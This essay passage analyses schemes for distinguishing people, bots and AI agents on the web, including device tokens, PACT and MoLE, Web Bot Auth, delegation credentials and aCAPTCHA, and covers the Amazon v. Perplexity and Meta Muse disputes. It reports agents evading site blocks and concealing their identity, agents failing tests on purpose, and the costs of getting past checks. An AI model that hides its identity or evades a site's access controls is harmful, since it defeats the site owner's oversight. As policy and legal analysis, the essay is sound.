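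A buyer who can wait needs fewer phones. With a limit of 100 tokens per phone per day, ten phones could earn 10,000 tokens in ten days. That delay would deter only buyers in a hurry, such as ticket resellers. A farm could also pay people to run its software on phones they already own. Someone who uses 20 tokens a day could sell the other 80 without giving up anything, much as the holder of a personhood credential could lend it for services they never use.

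The same check can reject an authorised agent. An assistant that runs on its user's phone can use that phone's tokens, but many assistants run elsewhere. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse, Meta's consumer agent, runs in a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Because Muse has no phone that Apple can attest to, a site that required device tokens would reject it, while still accepting requests from a spammer's rack of phones.

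### Web Environment Integrity

Google's Web Environment Integrity proposal would have let a site request a signed statement about the visitor's browser, operating system and device, then refuse anyone whose software it didn't recognise. Mozilla argues that users would have lost control because the attester would have decided which devices and operating systems were acceptable, and the site would have decided which browsers were. If many sites had kept lists of approved browsers, a new browser would have had almost no chance of succeeding.

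As a partial remedy, the proposal's engineers considered withholding the statement on a small share of visits, so that a site that refused everyone without a statement would lose some honest visitors. But a bot could have claimed to be one of those visitors, which would have made bots harder to block. Google abandoned the proposal in 2023.

Apple's tokens reveal much less to the site, but Mozilla objects to them for a similar reason. They work only if the manufacturer has ultimate control over what the owner's device runs. If sites required them, access to the web would depend on buying expensive hardware from a few companies.

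### PACT and the limit on use

In June 2026, Cloudflare announced an alternative called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Mozilla argues that a site can fight bulk abuse by checking that each visitor is within a rate limit tied to something an abuser can't cheaply copy, without learning who the visitor is or what software they use. A phone would qualify, but so would a paid subscription, a phone number or an established account.

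The following month, engineers from Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare published draft specifications for a system with the same parts. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, describe two roles. An Anchor already has a relationship with the visitor and vouches for them, and a Moderator controls access to a site. The site can be its own Moderator or share one with other sites. *MoLE Architecture* divides the process into three stages. For someone who subscribes to a virtual private network (VPN), a service that hides its customers' internet addresses, they would work like this:

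1. **Endorsement.** The VPN company acts as the Anchor and gives the subscriber's browser a few endorsements.
2. **Redeem and issue.** The subscriber visits a news site. The browser spends one endorsement and receives a credential from the site's Moderator, which learns that an Anchor it trusts vouched for the visitor but not which one.
3. **Presentation.** The browser shows the credential on each visit, and the Moderator decides whether to allow access and updates the credential.

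A companion draft, *MoLE Protocols* (2026), specifies two ways of hiding the Anchor and three kinds of credential. Hiding the Anchor matters because the list of organisations that vouch for a person would reveal a lot about them and could serve as a fingerprint.

Mozilla's account of how credentials change over time relies on Anonymous Credit Tokens, which *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) compares to single-use credentials. Each token can hold a balance, and the site returns a new one whenever the visitor spends the old one. In an invented example, a credential starts with 100 credits, reading a page uses one and posting a comment uses ten. After reading five pages and posting a comment, the visitor has 85 credits left. At each step, the site can check that the balance is high enough without learning the exact balance. It can add credits for good behaviour, deduct them for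 suspicious behaviour, or end the visitor's access by not returning a credential.

### What PACT would cost an abuser

To hide which Anchor vouched for a user, the Moderator must give everyone the same starting balance. If subscribers started with more than people with a free account, the balance would reveal their Anchor. Mozilla says a uniform balance has to be set for the weakest Anchor that the Moderator accepts.

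An abuser would look for that weakest Anchor too. If meeting an Anchor's conditions costs A, the Anchor gives out n endorsements, and each resulting credential allows b page views, then one page costs

A / (n × b).

Suppose one Anchor requires a $5 subscription and another requires a US phone number, for which a verification code costs about $0.26. Assume each gives ten endorsements and each credential allows 100 page views. Scraping a million pages would then cost $5,000 with subscriptions and $260 with phone numbers. Solving one CAPTCHA per page, at $1 per thousand, would cost $1,000. Adding a weak Anchor could therefore make PACT cheaper to get past than the CAPTCHAs it replaces.

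*MoLE Architecture* gives the Moderator two remedies: to stop trusting particular visitors, or to stop trusting the Anchor that vouched for them. The second is difficult because the Moderator can't see which Anchor was responsible. Mozilla suggests that browsers submit encrypted reports, which the system would combine into a score for each Anchor without exposing any one visitor. How well this works will largely determine whether Moderators can safely accept small or unfamiliar Anchors.

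PACT also doesn't limit each person to one credential. Someone with a VPN subscription, a newspaper account and a verified phone number might obtain an endorsement from each. If the Moderator cuts off one credential, that person can use another endorsement to come back, whereas with a personhood credential they would return under the same pseudonym. PACT is therefore better suited to limiting scraping or password guessing than to running a fair poll.

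Mozilla allows for agents in two ways. An agent can use its user's credentials, in which case the user bears the consequences of its actions and the site gives it no more access than it would give the user. A user with a single assistant would hardly notice this limit, but someone running a hundred agents on the same credentials would soon reach it. Alternatively, the company that runs the agent can become an Anchor and vouch for it.

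### Open browsers and new gatekeepers

Critics doubt that the system would stay open. *PACT* (2026), an essay published the day after Cloudflare's announcement, objects that much legitimate traffic has no relationship with an issuer. Its examples include internet measurement, security research, archiving, feed readers, Tor and less common browsers. The essay also predicts that abusers would farm tokens from issuers, and that the companies would respond by requiring hardware attestation, the feature critics disliked in Web Environment Integrity.

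Mozilla replies that any website could be an Anchor, each Moderator could choose which Anchors to trust, and each site could choose its Moderator. A person with no suitable endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, so nobody would be worse off than today. This answers the objection for a person using Tor but not for an archive's crawler, which can't easily do either. Abusers could also get in by solving a CAPTCHA, unless the Moderator gives visitors who use that route a smaller allowance.

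The prediction about hardware is harder to dismiss. If farms obtained endorsements in bulk from free accounts, sites would want scarcer evidence, and a device maker's statement is among the easiest for a large site to obtain. Mozilla concedes that sites without good information about Anchors would choose conservatively, which could create new gatekeepers. Under its design, a site can add an unfamiliar Anchor but has little reason to take the risk.

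Cloudflare's announced partners did not include Apple. Prosopo (2026), which sells bot-management software, lists Apple's position, trust in issuers and governance as open questions. Mozilla says many details remain to be worked out, including a rigorous analysis of privacy and security.

### Requests that agents sign

Instead of hiding the source of a request, a site can ask agents to reveal it. Many programs already send a "user-agent string", a line of text naming the software, but any program can copy someone else's. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard, replaces that claim with a signature:

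1. The company that runs an agent creates a private key and a public key, and publishes the public key on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, it signs details such as the destination and the time with the private key.
3. It includes the signature in the request and says where to find the public key.
4. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A scraper can no longer pose as a well-known assistant unless it steals that assistant's key, and the time limit makes it harder to reuse an old request. The site can then admit assistants from companies it trusts, give them their own rate limits and complain to the right company if an assistant misbehaves. The site still doesn't know who the agent is acting for, or whether that person approved the request.

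According to *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on Web Bot Auth to let merchants recognise registered agents and link them to customers. Google has also extended reCAPTCHA to agents. It uses signals such as a signature to classify a visitor as an agent, then estimates the agent's intent from its behaviour, for example to distinguish a personal assistant from a ticket reseller's fleet of agents.

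### Credentials that record permission

Tobin South, who also worked on the personhood proposal, and his colleagues set out a fuller approach in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extend the standards that let people log in to one service with an account from another. One credential identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a third, the delegation credential, records what the user has allowed that agent to do.

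Suppose Maya asks an agent to buy two concert tickets for no more than $150 by Friday. The delegation credential would name Maya and the agent and state those limits. A ticket site could check that Maya had authorised this agent, and refuse if it tried to buy six tickets. If something went wrong, the credential would show whether the agent had exceeded its instructions or Maya had asked for the wrong thing.

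This gives the site evidence of intent and accountability, which a CAPTCHA does not provide. It also makes hiring a stranger less useful, because the stranger can authorise purchases only in their own name. But the site has to trust whoever confirmed Maya's identity, and she loses some privacy. Valverde (2026) tries to reduce that loss in *PACT*, an unrelated draft with the same abbreviation. *PACT* attaches limits on use to each permission, asks for the user's consent according to the risk, and narrows the permission when one agent passes work to another.

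World has built a scheme that reveals less about the user. A person can link their World ID to an agent, which can then show websites that it is linked to a verified human without naming them. A site can set allowances per person instead of per agent, so someone running a hundred agents gets no more free trials than someone running one. The link does not show that the person approved a particular action, and an agent linked to a rented World ID would look the same as one linked to its user's own.

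### A test that only agents should pass

None of these signatures shows that the visitor is an AI agent. A person or a simple script could use an agent's key, and the site could not detect the difference. This doesn't matter for most sites, but some services, such as the social network Moltbook, are meant only for agents. Xu and colleagues designed aCAPTCHA, published in March 2026, for these services.

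They define an agent by three abilities: acting (for example, by sending web requests), reasoning about ordinary language, and remembering information between steps. The visitor must show all three within a time limit τ, set much longer than an AI system needs and much shorter than a person needs. The server generates a scenario in ordinary language. To complete it, the visitor must request a series of web addresses in the right order, using information from earlier steps.

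| Visitor | Acts | Reasons | Remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, within the time limit | No | No | No |
| Ordinary script | Yes | No | Yes |
| Script that only forwards text to a language model | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Xu and colleagues say that a ten-line script could do the calculations required by earlier tests of this kind. They report that preliminary trials with real agents and simulated humans supported their own design. Their definition of an agent excludes any that reasons too slowly. That could matter in practice, since slow reasoning was the main reason some capable models failed live reCAPTCHA sessions.

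The test can also be relayed in the same way as a CAPTCHA. A person who wants to join a network for agents can have an agent pass the test and then take over the account. Because agents work quickly, the time limit would do little to prevent this. A site also cannot use aCAPTCHA to keep agents out, because an agent posing as a human can skip the test or fail it on purpose.

### Why an agent would identify itself

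Signing requests with Web Bot Auth is voluntary, so an unsigned request might come from a person, a bot or an agent that hasn't identified itself. A site can't refuse all unsigned requests, because people browsing for themselves don't sign either. Web Bot Auth therefore helps a site identify the agents that sign, but the site still needs CAPTCHAs, rate limits or identity checks for other visitors. Ideally, it would reserve the strictest checks for valuable actions such as buying scarce tickets.

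The incentive to sign depends on how the site treats those who do. Let v be the value of a successful visit to the agent's operator, s the chance that the site serves an agent that identifies itself, and u the chance that an agent gets through without doing so. If hiding carries an expected penalty P, perhaps from a lawsuit, the operator gains by identifying its agent when

s × v > u × v − P.

Suppose a visit is worth $5 to an agent's operator and a hidden agent gets through 60% of the time (both figures are invented). Hiding the agent is then worth $3 a visit on average, before any penalty. If the site serves 90% of the agents that identify themselves, identifying the agent is worth $4.50, so the operator gains more by doing so even without a penalty. If the site blocks all of them, the operator does better by identifying the agent only when the expected penalty for hiding it is more than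 $3 a visit. A site that asks agents to identify themselves so that it can block them therefore gives operators a reason to hide them.

An operator can also sign everything that leaves its servers, so that the agent cannot choose whether its traffic is signed. If the agent strayed from its instructions, its traffic would still identify the operator, unless it found another route to the internet. This is useful for a company that wants to be accountable but has no effect on an abuser who runs their own software.

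### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts are now considering what happens when a user authorises an agent that the site does not want. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon while logged in to the customer's account. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise such products. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

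Amazon says it tried a technical barrier before taking legal action. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it blocked Comet from customers' accounts on 19 August 2025, and that Perplexity, which has its own programmers, released an update within 24 hours that evaded the block. Amazon sent its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) on 31 October and sued in November.

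Amazon's lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against unauthorised computer access, and a similar California law. Amazon compared Perplexity's conduct to trespass with code instead of a lockpick, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Perplexity called the legal threat bullying and said it endangered users' freedom to choose their assistants. On the legal question, it argued that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

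Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon an injunction on 9 March 2026, according to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day. She relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case involving Facebook, and found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws by continuing after Amazon's letter. She barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

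Outside groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI supported Perplexity. In a separate brief, the Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers from collecting information online (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026).

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges decided the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so its users had "accessed" Amazon's computers through their own computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an agent.

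On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the legal-information site FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused Amazon's latest request on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place.

The judges limited their ruling to the meaning of "access" in the anti-hacking laws and to the facts before them, so it does not give authorised agents a general right of entry. They noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with its customers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about what its servers did.

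### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. It also said Meta had refused a request to leave Amazon out of the product. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it kept passwords in secure storage, where the agent could use them without seeing them.

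Muse carries out tasks for its users, including purchases they have authorised. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from OpenAI and Google.

Amazon's best argument is that a business can choose its intermediaries. A spokesperson compared shopping agents to food-delivery apps, saying such apps should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. An agent that holds passwords also creates a security risk, and Amazon may have to deal with the customer when an order goes wrong.

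The main reply is that the customer is already entitled to shop on Amazon and has only chosen a different tool to do it. Amazon also has a commercial reason to object. It earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about 10% of its revenue, and ads are less effective when an agent goes straight to the requested product. The security concern may still be valid, but this commercial motive makes a site's refusal of an agent weak evidence that the agent is harmful.

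The ruling on Comet may not protect Muse. The Ninth Circuit emphasised that Comet's users reached Amazon through their own computers, whereas Muse runs on Meta's. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look more closely at what an agent's provider does, which risks different results for similar products. He also points out that if the user is the one accessing the site, the user may be the one sued. Amazon would probably find it easier to close customers' accounts than to sue them.

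PACT would not settle this dispute. Amazon wants to know which visits come from agents so that it can refuse them, and Mozilla's design is meant to make it unnecessary to know. PACT would let Amazon limit how many requests a customer's agent makes, but Amazon could not tell an agent carrying the customer's own credentials from the customer.
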